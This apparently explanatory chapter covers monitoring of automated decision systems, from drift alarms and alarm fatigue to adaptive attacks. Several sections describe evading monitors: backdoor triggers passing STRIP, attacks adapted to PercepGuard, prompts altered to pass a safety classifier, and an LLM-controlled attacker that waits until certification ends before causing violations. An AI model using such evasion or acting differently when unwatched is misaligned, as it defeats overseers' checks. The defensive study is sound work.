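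Two simple rules for stopping a coding agent early used how much it looped and how many types of action it had taken. They flagged 95.5% of failing runs, on average when a run was about a third complete. Of the runs they flagged, 85.9% failed, but flagging every run would have been almost as precise, because 84.3% of all runs failed. A stricter rule based only on looping was more precise, as 95.6% of the runs it flagged failed, but it caught just 45% of the failures.

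These tests concern the failure of individual runs, not drift in an agent over months, but one result is relevant to drift because it shows what may happen when a provider replaces the model. On customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues trained the failure predictor on one language model's runs and tested it on another's. The average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79, and the worst case was 0.54. Yet a map built from one model's runs still accounted for 96% to 99% of the steps that other models took. A monitor that looked only for unfamiliar steps would therefore have detected little change, even though the failure predictor had become less reliable.

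### When the record fits both verdicts

Some drift may be impossible to confirm or rule out from a system's own record, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, define as every input, internal state, output and log that the system can read. They argue that if two possible runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

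Making the verdict random does not help either. When sound and drifted runs leave identical records, a monitor that passes 90% of those records at random passes 90% of the drifted runs as well as 90% of the sound ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from outside the record. Their example is a bibliography entry, which reads the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

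Li and colleagues also argue that human judgment is necessary. The argument about identical records doesn't show this on its own, because an automatic feed of repayment data could give the lender the missing information. Their claim depends on a separate premise, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise a system's goals.

The conclusion about monitors follows from the premise, so its importance depends on how often two such runs can occur. They can occur for the lender, because concept drift can cause more borrowers to default while applications and decisions look the same. Solozobov constructed a case of this kind by relabelling card payments.

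Li and colleagues accept that the premise fails in systems where the record is enough to work out the right answer, as when a program checks a mathematical proof. Whether it holds also depends on what the operator logs. In the experiment by Saeed and colleagues, the model's confidence looked the same before and after class-prior shift, but its predicted labels looked different. An operator who logged the labels could tell whether the mix of classes had changed, but not whether the answers had got worse. Once the lender adds repayment records to its log, it can judge last year's loans but not this week's.

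The condition that records be truly identical is also hard to meet. Li and colleagues use "certification" to mean a correct verdict on every run that could occur, and an alarm can be useful without meeting that standard. Honest applicants could in principle have produced the incomes recorded on the payroll Tuesday, so the record could not certify a fault, but the analyst still had good reason to call the supplier.

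A monitor's silence is stronger evidence against some kinds of drift than others. In Saeed and colleagues' test with the smaller model, the label monitor stayed silent on 5% of streams with class-prior shift and 94% of normal streams, so its silence cut the odds of such a shift by a factor of about 19. The entropy monitor stayed silent on all of the shifted streams and 96% of the normal ones, so its silence was no evidence against the shift.

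## Can the same signals reveal an attack?

Those odds hold for drift because drift doesn't depend on the monitor. But an attacker may know the monitor's rule, and chooses when a change begins, how large it is and whether it raises or lowers each statistic.

Suppose fraudsters use invented identities to get loans approved by a lender's automated system. The lender runs a CUSUM on daily approvals (k = 0.5, h = 5), which gives a false alarm about once every 465 days. If the fraudsters add 30 approvals a day, the alarm sounds after about four days and 120 loans. If they add only 5 a day, it sounds after about 80 days and 400 loans. Drift could also be this small by chance, but nothing would keep it small. If the lender used a rolling baseline, which absorbs slow change, patient fraudsters might never trigger an alarm.

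### What each kind of attack leaves behind

In an input attack, someone alters the system's input, for example with a forged payslip or a printed pattern that makes a camera system mislabel a car. In a poisoning attack, someone adds false examples to the records a model learns from. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a feature the attacker chooses, such as a small mark on an image, that makes an otherwise normal model give the answer the attacker wants. Probing means submitting many slightly different cases to find the system's cut-offs.

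The table shows what each attack would probably do to the lender's signals.

| Attack | Signals that would move | Signals that may look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Approvals rise; more applications conflict with independent records | Predictive entropy, if the model is confidently wrong |
| Poisoned training data | After retraining, replayed cases agree less often with old decisions and accuracy on seeded cases falls | The inputs to the live system |
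| Hidden trigger | Triggered cases keep the same answer when other details change, so entropy under such changes is low | Replay, overall accuracy and decision mix, while the trigger is rare |
| Probing | Near-identical applications increase and their decisions flip more often; predictive entropy and referrals rise as cases gather near the cut-offs | Replay and accuracy on ordinary cases |

Harmless events can move the same signals. A comparison site that fills in forms automatically would also send the lender many near-identical applications.

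### Labels that don't fit the motion

Video gives a monitor many chances to detect an altered input. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that flags an object as suspect if it keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. It also describes one that learns how labels normally change over time and how large objects usually are in each part of the picture. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects a laser scanner detects with those it should detect, given how objects were moving.

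Such checks work best when an attack is brief or unsteady. The 2021 paper left attacks lasting many frames to future work. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise inconsistencies between successive frames and between cameras with overlapping views, so a steady false image from one camera could still conflict with the image from another.

A steady wrong label can also conflict with the way the object moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a system that detects this conflict. A car's vision software gives each object a label and draws a box around it in every frame. PercepGuard uses a neural network to predict the type of object from only the box's position, height and width over time, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the label. A car mislabeled "person" will usually still have a wide box and keep pace with traffic.

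In some tests, PercepGuard also used the speed of its own car and the object's relative speed:

| Attacker | Information PercepGuard used | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | Boxes | Almost 100% |
| Adapts to the check | Boxes | 86% |
| Adapts to the check | Boxes and speeds | 99% |
| Adapts and falsifies both speeds | Boxes and speeds | 73% |
| Adapts and alters most of the scene | Boxes | 42% |
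| Adapts and alters most of the scene | Boxes and speeds | 97% |

The tests with speeds used simulated driving and the others used real video, so the speeds may not explain the whole improvement. The speeds probably helped because the attacker couldn't change them. When the attacker controlled the camera and both speed readings, PercepGuard did worse than with boxes alone. On the road it detected 43 of 45 attacks, and in the video tests it raised a false alarm for about 5% of normal objects.

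Later tests were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested it against a different kind of attack, aimed at drones that follow a person. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it but only 2.8% of those that were, with 0.7% false alarms.

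PercepGuard's basic version takes both the label and the motion from the camera, so one attack can affect both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) instead compares a vessel's label from a shore camera with its motion on radar, to detect hostile uncrewed boats that look like ordinary traffic. In simulations built from recorded vessel tracks, one check measured how quickly a boat labelled as recreational was approaching the protected site. It flagged 94% to 95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%.

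The speed check was still useful because it caught some indirect approaches that the closing-rate check missed. At least one of the checks gave a false alarm on 4.9% of normal tracks overall and 12.3% of recreational ones. The simulations used transponder data instead of radar, so the results don't account for radar errors.

### Answers that are too hard to change

Replaying stored cases won't reveal a hidden trigger unless one of the cases contains it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a method for image classifiers, checks each input as it arrives. It makes many copies of the image, blends a different picture into each one, and measures the entropy of the model's answers. Blending should make the model less certain about a normal image. If the image contains a trigger, the model tends to keep giving the attacker's answer with high confidence.

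Suppose a model recognises the ten digits. For a blended copy of a normal image, it might give three digits probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an entropy of 1.49 bits. For a blended copy of a triggered image, it might give one digit 99% and divide the rest equally among the other nine, an entropy of 0.11 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the copies and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low.

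The lender could apply the same idea by replacing an applicant's income, debts and payment history with other people's. If the system approves every version, some remaining detail, such as a broker's code, may be deciding the case. Unlike the consistency checks described earlier, this test detects decisions that stay the same when they should change. Testing 100 versions of each application would take 100,000 extra runs of the model a day.

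STRIP is no longer a dependable defence by itself. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that an attacker who knows about STRIP's entropy check can make triggered inputs pass it.

### Entropy alarms in network security

Entropy alarms have been used longest in network security. In a flood, or denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a server so much traffic that ordinary users can't reach it. Suppose 1,000 packets are normally spread evenly over 100 servers, so the entropy of the destination addresses is log2 100, or 6.64 bits. If a flood sends another 1,000 packets to one server, that server receives about half of all traffic, and the entropy falls to 4.28 bits. The entropy of the source addresses may rise if the flood seems to come from many places.

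Other attacks change entropy in different ways. A port scan tries many ports (numbered entry points) on a few machines, which lowers the entropy of destination addresses and raises that of destination ports. A network scan tries a few ports on many machines and has the opposite effect.

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, monitored these entropies and the volume of traffic for three weeks on Abilene, a network that connected more than 200 American universities. They sorted the 444 alarms by hand and found 27 floods and 58 scans. The volume measures had missed every scan because scans send little data.

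Floods and scans together made up only 19% of the alarms. Half came from unusually large transfers between two points, most of them routine measurements of network speed. Others came from equipment failures or sudden crowds of legitimate users, and 64 had no clear explanation. Lakhina and colleagues put false alarms at about 10%, but they counted any unusual event as a correct detection. A team looking only for attacks would have found most of the alarms irrelevant.

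Özçelik and Brooks (2015), in *Deceiving entropy based DoS detection*, showed that an attacker can keep entropy within its expected range during a flood. The attacker can then avoid detection or make the detector too unreliable to use. Ten years earlier, Lakhina and colleagues had expected imitating typical traffic to be "a challenging task" for an attacker.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on entropy combined with other measurements. Entropy did not improve accuracy over ordinary measurements such as packet counts. When the researchers replayed 703,000 network connections as live traffic, a fixed threshold caught only 8% of attacks. The AUROC was still 0.84 to 0.86, so the scores helped distinguish attacks from normal traffic, but the threshold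 was in the wrong place.

A new threshold might not help with new kinds of attack. The detection rate fell to zero on families of attacks left out of the training data, while the F1 score stayed above 0.998. Like overall accuracy, the F1 score can be high even when a detector fails on rare cases.

### A classifier the attacker did not target

Leong also tested the monitor of safety-classifier scores on 22 harmful prompts altered to look harmless to the classifier. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. But the same prompts scored much higher than normal on Llama Guard, a classifier the attack had not targeted, and a monitor of those scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

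Leong then compared the two classifiers' scores on each prompt and flagged the prompt if the scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. An automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts, and 49 then scored low enough to pass the targeted classifier. The check flagged 37 of those 49, but only six when random text of the same length replaced the attack's additions.

The best single alternative to Llama Guard flagged 46 of the 49. Together, the two flagged 48, and adding a third classifier caught no more. But if each comparison flags 5% of clean prompts, two together could flag up to 10%. Under a different rule, GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, flagged about 84% of the 49 and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

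An attacker who knew about the second classifier did better.

### How much harm can pass before an alarm?

Leong also simulated attacks that made up a small, constant share of the traffic. At 12%, a CUSUM on the scores took 88 prompts to detect the attack, by which time about 11 attack prompts had arrived. At 4%, it took about 930 prompts, about 37 of them attacks. As with the lender's fraudsters, the slower attack did more damage before the alarm. These delays may not carry over to live use, because when the harmless traffic was more varied, CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one of two runs and barely changed in the other.

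A test that ends can let through far more. Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an evaluator who certifies a system after S trials and then stops checking it. An attacker leaves the system alone until certification and interferes afterwards, causing a violation with probability v on each trial. Over n trials, the expected number of violations after certification is

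v × (average of n − S, counting negative values as zero)

If certification always comes after 100 of 1,000 tasks and v is 50%, the expected number is 450. A stricter test can delay certification but can't distinguish this system from a sound one, because both produce the same results until the test ends. This is the problem of identical records again, except that the attacker creates it deliberately. The result assumes that the attacker can tell when certification happens and still has access afterwards.

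Singh tried this with AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 test histories led to certification. Each then continued for four more tasks, once with the attack and once without. Violations occurred in 96 of the 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed without it.

The remedy is to keep monitoring and to stop the system when an alarm sounds. Singh's monitor is a betting test that divides its stake among many possible violation rates, all above a reference rate p that the operator accepts as normal. It shuts the system down permanently when the stake reaches 1/α. Over H tasks, the number of violations above the reference rate can't exceed

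√[½ H (ln(H/α) + (1 − p)/(4p))] + 1

This limit holds even if the attacker can see the stake. With α at 5% and a reference rate of 22.5%, the limit is about 22 excess violations for 100 tasks and 257 for 10,000. Singh's exact calculations for 100 tasks in two settings gave an excess of about 14 with this monitor, compared with 24 to 35 with a monitor that bet on a single rate.

An attacker can also hide violations within the reference rate. At 22.5%, another 22 or 23 violations in 100 tasks would count as normal, even if a sound system would have had none.

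In a live test, each deployment had up to 24 tasks, and the attacker knew the rule and saw the current stake. Monitoring reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, but also reduced the number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.21. Without monitoring, there was one violation every two tasks, so 12.21 tasks would have produced about six. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came from stopping early. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 deployments without an attack.

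Singh's limit also requires a trustworthy result after each task, which the lender doesn't have.

### Secrecy, variety and cost

Keeping a check secret may slow an attacker, but it is a weak defence on its own. Singh also hid the moment of certification from a language model controlling the attack, leaving it only unreliable clues. On average, the model estimated a 7% chance that the test was over while it was still running, and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the clues were pure noise. That difference was no longer clear when Singh counted undefined outcomes in the least favourable way.

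Randomising a test that eventually ends doesn't remove the limit, because the attacker can wait until it is over. Permanent random checks are more useful. If the lender always reviews a random 10% of decisions, fraudsters who need 22 loans have about a one in 10 chance of avoiding every review, and those who need 44 have about a one in 100 chance. This works even if the fraudsters know the rule, as long as they can't predict which cases the lender will pick and the reviewers can recognise a fraudulent application. Leong mentions changing the second classifier regularly so that attackers learn less about it, but did not test this.

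Using several signals helps most when the attacker can't control them all. PercepGuard's results with true and falsified speeds support this, as does using radar to check a camera. Using models with different designs seems to matter less. Leong found no clear advantage in taking a second classifier from a different family of models, although four classifiers are too few to settle the question. For the lender, income figures from a tax authority would be a better check on forged payslips than a second model that reads the same payslips.

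Even a check that an attacker can evade may make the attack harder. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) reported that attackers who adapted to VOGUES, their successor to PercepGuard, had to make alterations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks. That advantage may not last, since Xie and colleagues found that VOGUES flagged 88.8% of attacks that were not adapted to it but 52.4% of those that were.

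Attackers may find delay harder to avoid. In Reifschneider's simulations, a boat that stays below the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, compared with nine minutes at 40 knots. The defenders benefit only if they use that time to inspect approaching boats, because the alarm itself can give as little as about a minute's warning.

The lender may also notice slow fraud in its repayment records. If the fraudsters take out 5 loans a day, the CUSUM will take about 80 days on average to raise an alarm. By then, two monthly payments will have come due on the earliest loans. Unless the fraudsters make those payments, the records will show an unusual number of new borrowers who have never paid anything back.

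## What do false alarms cost?

Suppose the lender checks its approvals ten times a day against three-sigma limits, which raise a false alarm on 0.27% of normal checks. That comes to about 9.9 false alarms a year. If the system develops four real faults a year and the monitor catches 90% of them, there are also 3.6 correct alarms. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a real problem, is then

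3.6 / (3.6 + 9.9) ≈ 27%

Almost three alarms in four are false, even though the monitor raises no alarm on 99.73% of normal checks. With 20 such signals, the lender would get about 197 false alarms a year, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real.

These figures assume that the checks are independent, that each fault causes one alarm however long it lasts, and that the other 19 signals catch nothing the first one missed. The last assumption hardly matters, because precision would still be 2% even if the 20 signals together caught every fault. Related signals would often raise false alarms together, so the analyst would have fewer than 197 incidents to investigate. Correcting the thresholds for the number of signals would bring false alarms back to about 10 a year but make each signal less sensitive.

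### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the problem is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

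P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) P(fault) / [P(alarm | fault) P(fault) + P(alarm | no fault) P(no fault)]

Axelsson applied it to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. A hypothetical small site produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions account for 20 of them, or one in 50,000. If the detector flags all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the other records, its precision is 66%. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records, precision drops to 58%. But if it flags one in 1,000 of the other records, precision falls to 2%, even with perfect detection. When the target is this rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

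Hospitals face a milder version of the problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Precision was 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one. If 20% of stays had involved sepsis and the alert rates had stayed the same, precision would have been 56%.

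### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is too loose, because a missed fault may cost far more than a false alarm. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of leaving a fault undetected until the next check. If the probability of a fault, given the latest data, is p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

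p / (1 − p) > F / M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds of a fault before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are with a fault than without one. The lender should therefore raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > odds against a fault × F / M

Take the payroll fault, which cut approvals from 70% to 56%. With ten windows of 100 decisions a day and four faults a year, the odds against a fault starting in any one window are about 912 to 1. For a window with a approvals, the likelihood ratio is

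(0.56/0.70)^a × (0.44/0.30)^(100 − a)

Suppose a false alarm costs £130 in staff time and each applicant wrongly declined would have earned the lender £100. The fault makes the system wrongly decline about 13 applicants per window, so missing the fault for one window costs about £1,300, ten times as much as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio therefore has to exceed 91 to justify an alarm. The ratio is 78 for a window with 56 approvals and 143 for one with 55, so the alarm should sound at 55 or fewer approvals.

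The lender might also count the harm to applicants. If it puts the total loss at £1,000 per wrongly declined applicant, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed only 9.1, and the limit rises to 59 approvals. The table adds a third case, in which the lower cost ratio applies but faults are ten times rarer. The table's precision figures assume that each fault continues until the monitor catches it.

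| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Real faults a year | Alarm at or below | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the fault in one window | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 55 approvals | 4 | 46% | 50% |
| 100 times | 4 | 59 approvals | 46 | 76% | 8% |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 51 approvals | 0.2 | 18% | 68% |

In the second case, a monitor whose alarms are false 92% of the time is the right choice. Its 46 false alarms cost about £6,000 a year, less than half the cost of one missed window. It catches faults almost one window sooner on average than a monitor with a limit of 55, and this saves about £45,000 a year.

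The lender would be guessing at most of these inputs. It may have had four faults last year, but that is a poor guide to next year, and nobody has an agreed price for a wrongly declined loan. The limit depends only on the product of the odds and the cost ratio, so a tenfold error in either one moves it by about four approvals. Across the table, the product varies a hundredfold, which moves the limit only from 51 to 59 but raises false alarms from one every five years to almost one a week. Rough estimates are therefore enough to put the limit in a sensible range, but not to predict how many alarms the staff will have to handle.

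The calculation also assumes a fault of known size. A smaller fault gives likelihood ratios closer to 1, so a single window would rarely justify an alarm. The lender would have to add up evidence over several windows, as CUSUM does.

### What goes into the cost of a false alarm

Staff time is the easiest part to count. If 20 signals produce 197 false alarms a year and the analyst spends two hours on each, the work takes about ten working weeks.

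Stopping the system does more harm. If the lender halts all decisions for those two hours, about 80 applicants have to wait each time, or about 16,000 over the year. Most will hardly notice, but someone who needs the money that afternoon to repair a car may lose a day's work. Sending cases to staff avoids the halt but lengthens the queue for people already waiting for a human decision.

An automatic response can also make a healthy system worse. After a false alarm from DDM, for example, the lender would replace a sound model with one trained on perhaps only a few hundred recent cases. In a vehicle, the response may be dangerous, so Uber's engineers added the one-second braking delay to the car that crashed in Tempe.

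False alarms also make people less likely to act on later alarms, and this harm is the hardest to quantify. If the analyst follows up only 27% of alarms, chosen more or less at random, and the monitor catches 90% of faults, the analyst will act on only 24% of faults. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson repeats old advice from the security trade that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

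### Evidence from the laboratory

People tend to disregard alarms after too many false ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Axelsson expected the effect to be severe, writing that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He drew on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching, and the rest responded to all the alarms or to none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% are true,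 responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

False alarms also slow people's responses, though perhaps only when precision is quite low. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but clearly slowed down at 25%.

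Four experiments with 256 people suggest that the effect of false alarms depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant. A red light marked containers of product as faulty, and between 10% and 90% of these alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. Of the 35 people for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

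In the second experiment, participants could inspect a container, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. This time nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms, and most people checked almost every one, even in the group where 90% of alarms were false. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group where 30% were false, because people there often trusted the light without checking. Because of the time spent checking, participants in the three low-precision groups completed about 19% fewer orders in their other task than similar groups in the first experiment.

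In the third experiment, nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference to how people responded, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task did affect how people responded, so a busy analyst may behave differently from one with time to check.

The students who ignored alarms in the first experiment had good reason to do so. They lost as many points for a wrong response as for a missed fault, so the best strategy was to ignore any alarm with a precision below 50%. By the cost rule above, a lender that loses ten times as much from a miss as from a false alarm should want its analyst to act on any alarm with more than a 9% chance of being true. But if the analyst is judged mainly on hours spent, the analyst's own best threshold could be much higher.

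### Evidence from hospitals and air traffic control

Hospital staff often use the term "alarm fatigue", which covers both numbness to frequent alarms and distrust of false ones. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 210 hours of care given by 36 nurses to 40 patients at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct readings but only 13% were actionable, and on the general ward only 1% were actionable. A monitor's precision can therefore be high or very low depending on whether an alarm counts as true when the reading is correct or only when it calls for action.

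The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared that with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 75% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
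| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, at least in intensive care. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms, but the slow responses became much slower. The top intensive-care group contained only 27 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. Nurses might also have had good reason to think that a child's later alarms came from the same loose sensor as the earlier ones.

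A larger study of 38 nurses and 100 children recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or 0.4%, were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Interviews suggest how this can harm patients. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), a nurse describes a colleague who had her back turned when a patient's blood pressure collapsed. Someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but recovered poorly.

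However, staff treat alarms differently depending on their severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 21 seconds for the less severe alarms, but less than one second for the most severe. The data didn't show which alarms were false, so they are better evidence about alarm volume than about precision.

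Air traffic control provides the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts at five US facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft were getting too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and didn't miss more of them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

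The comparison covers only five facilities, and 53% precision is high compared with the hospital wards. Other counts are worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in West African airspace to be false. The American results don't show that controllers would stay as responsive when 99% of alerts are false.

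The ability to check alarms may explain much of the difference between the two professions. Controllers can judge an alert at a glance by looking at the aircraft on their screen. In the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, most alarms sent the nurse a text message with a room number and the word "monitor", and the nurse had to walk to the room to learn more. But controllers and nurses also differ in training and workload, and no study here separated these causes. Time pressure may matter more than precision in some settings. Stanton reports in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that people picked out target alarms equally well whether these made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, but that how fast the alarms appeared affected detection.

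There is much less evidence on people who monitor automated decision systems. Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable drift detectors that raise too many false alarms, but the test of five detectors only counted alarms and had no human participants.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many alerts. They came from the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic records system. The model scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

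*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the surge at Michigan and three other health systems. It applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
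| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, but this can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 people would have been 14%, not 21%. Either the remaining and new patients really were at higher risk, or COVID-19 was triggering alerts when it shouldn't have. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so these alerts can't all be called false alarms. They point out that even correct alerts are disruptive when staff have no capacity to respond, and that hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis.

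The number of alerts was also slow to reflect the change. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. One week after the first case, it rose to 10.6%, while the number of alerts was still normal because there were fewer patients. A threshold on the share could have prompted a review one to two weeks before Michigan acted, although a single hospital's figures would be noisier than these pooled ones.

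Whether the pause helped or harmed patients is hard to judge. In 2021, after the pause, University of Michigan researchers published a study of past patient records in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Pausing a weak model does little harm, but sepsis alerts in general may save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used them. This association covers many different systems and can't be applied directly to this model, but it is a reason to consider how pausing a model could also harm patients.

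### Alarms too rare to keep anyone watching

Raising the threshold until alarms almost never sound also creates a risk that people stop looking for problems themselves. The aviation hazards listed in NLR's *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems* include a controller who ignores a true alert and one who relies on the automation and misses a deviation when no alert comes.

The rarity of faults encourages this reliance. With four faults a year and ten checks a day, silence would be correct on 99.9% of checks even if somebody had accidentally disconnected the monitor. The analyst could go for months without noticing. At the strictest limit in the lender's table, a working monitor would sound about once every 20 months, so many analysts would have no experience of alarms when one sounded.

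Direct evidence on complacency is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a green light meant that a container was probably sound. In one group, about one green light in seven was wrong, yet everyone passed almost all the containers with a green light. Participants could not check the containers, so this was their best option. When participants could check, they inspected more containers as the green light became less reliable, and even a fall from 98% to 93% made a clear difference. But they had learned those rates from practice with immediate feedback and from a table of the true figures. A lender's analyst gets neither, because a missed fault may appear only months later, in the repayment records.

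## What should happen when an alarm sounds?

On the Tuesday of the payroll fault, the lender's analyst stopped the system from issuing declines but let it keep approving loans. This was a suitable response because an income recorded at a twelfth of its true size could cause a wrong decline but was unlikely to cause a wrong approval. Stopping all decisions would have delayed hundreds of sound approvals, and only logging the alarm would have let the wrong declines continue.

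| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The deviation is small and mistakes are cheap to correct | Nobody may read the log |
| Review a sample of decisions | The cause is unclear and staff can correct mistakes later | Wrong decisions continue during the review |
| Refer more cases to staff | The fault affects a recognisable group of cases | Staff may not keep up |
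| Fall back to an earlier or simpler system | A recent update is the likely cause | The older system may fail on the same inputs |
| Halt | Mistakes are severe and permanent, and stopping is safe | Everyone loses the service |

Referring all declines on that Tuesday would have sent staff 440 applications instead of the usual 100. If they could handle 150 a day, the queue would grow by 290 a day, so the lender couldn't do this for long. Once the analyst had found the cause, the lender could refer only the low-income declines from the affected payroll supplier, which it could sustain for longer.

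Going back to last month's model would fix a bad update to the vendor's credit score, if the lender could also get the old score back. It wouldn't fix the payroll fault, because the old model would misread £4,000 in the same way. A cruder rule that ignored income would work while the supplier corrected the feed.

### Reversibility and time

The lender can reopen a wrongly declined application the next day, but it may never recover a loan paid to a fraudster. A sudden jump in approvals therefore justifies holding payments immediately, while a similar jump in declines may leave time to review a sample first.

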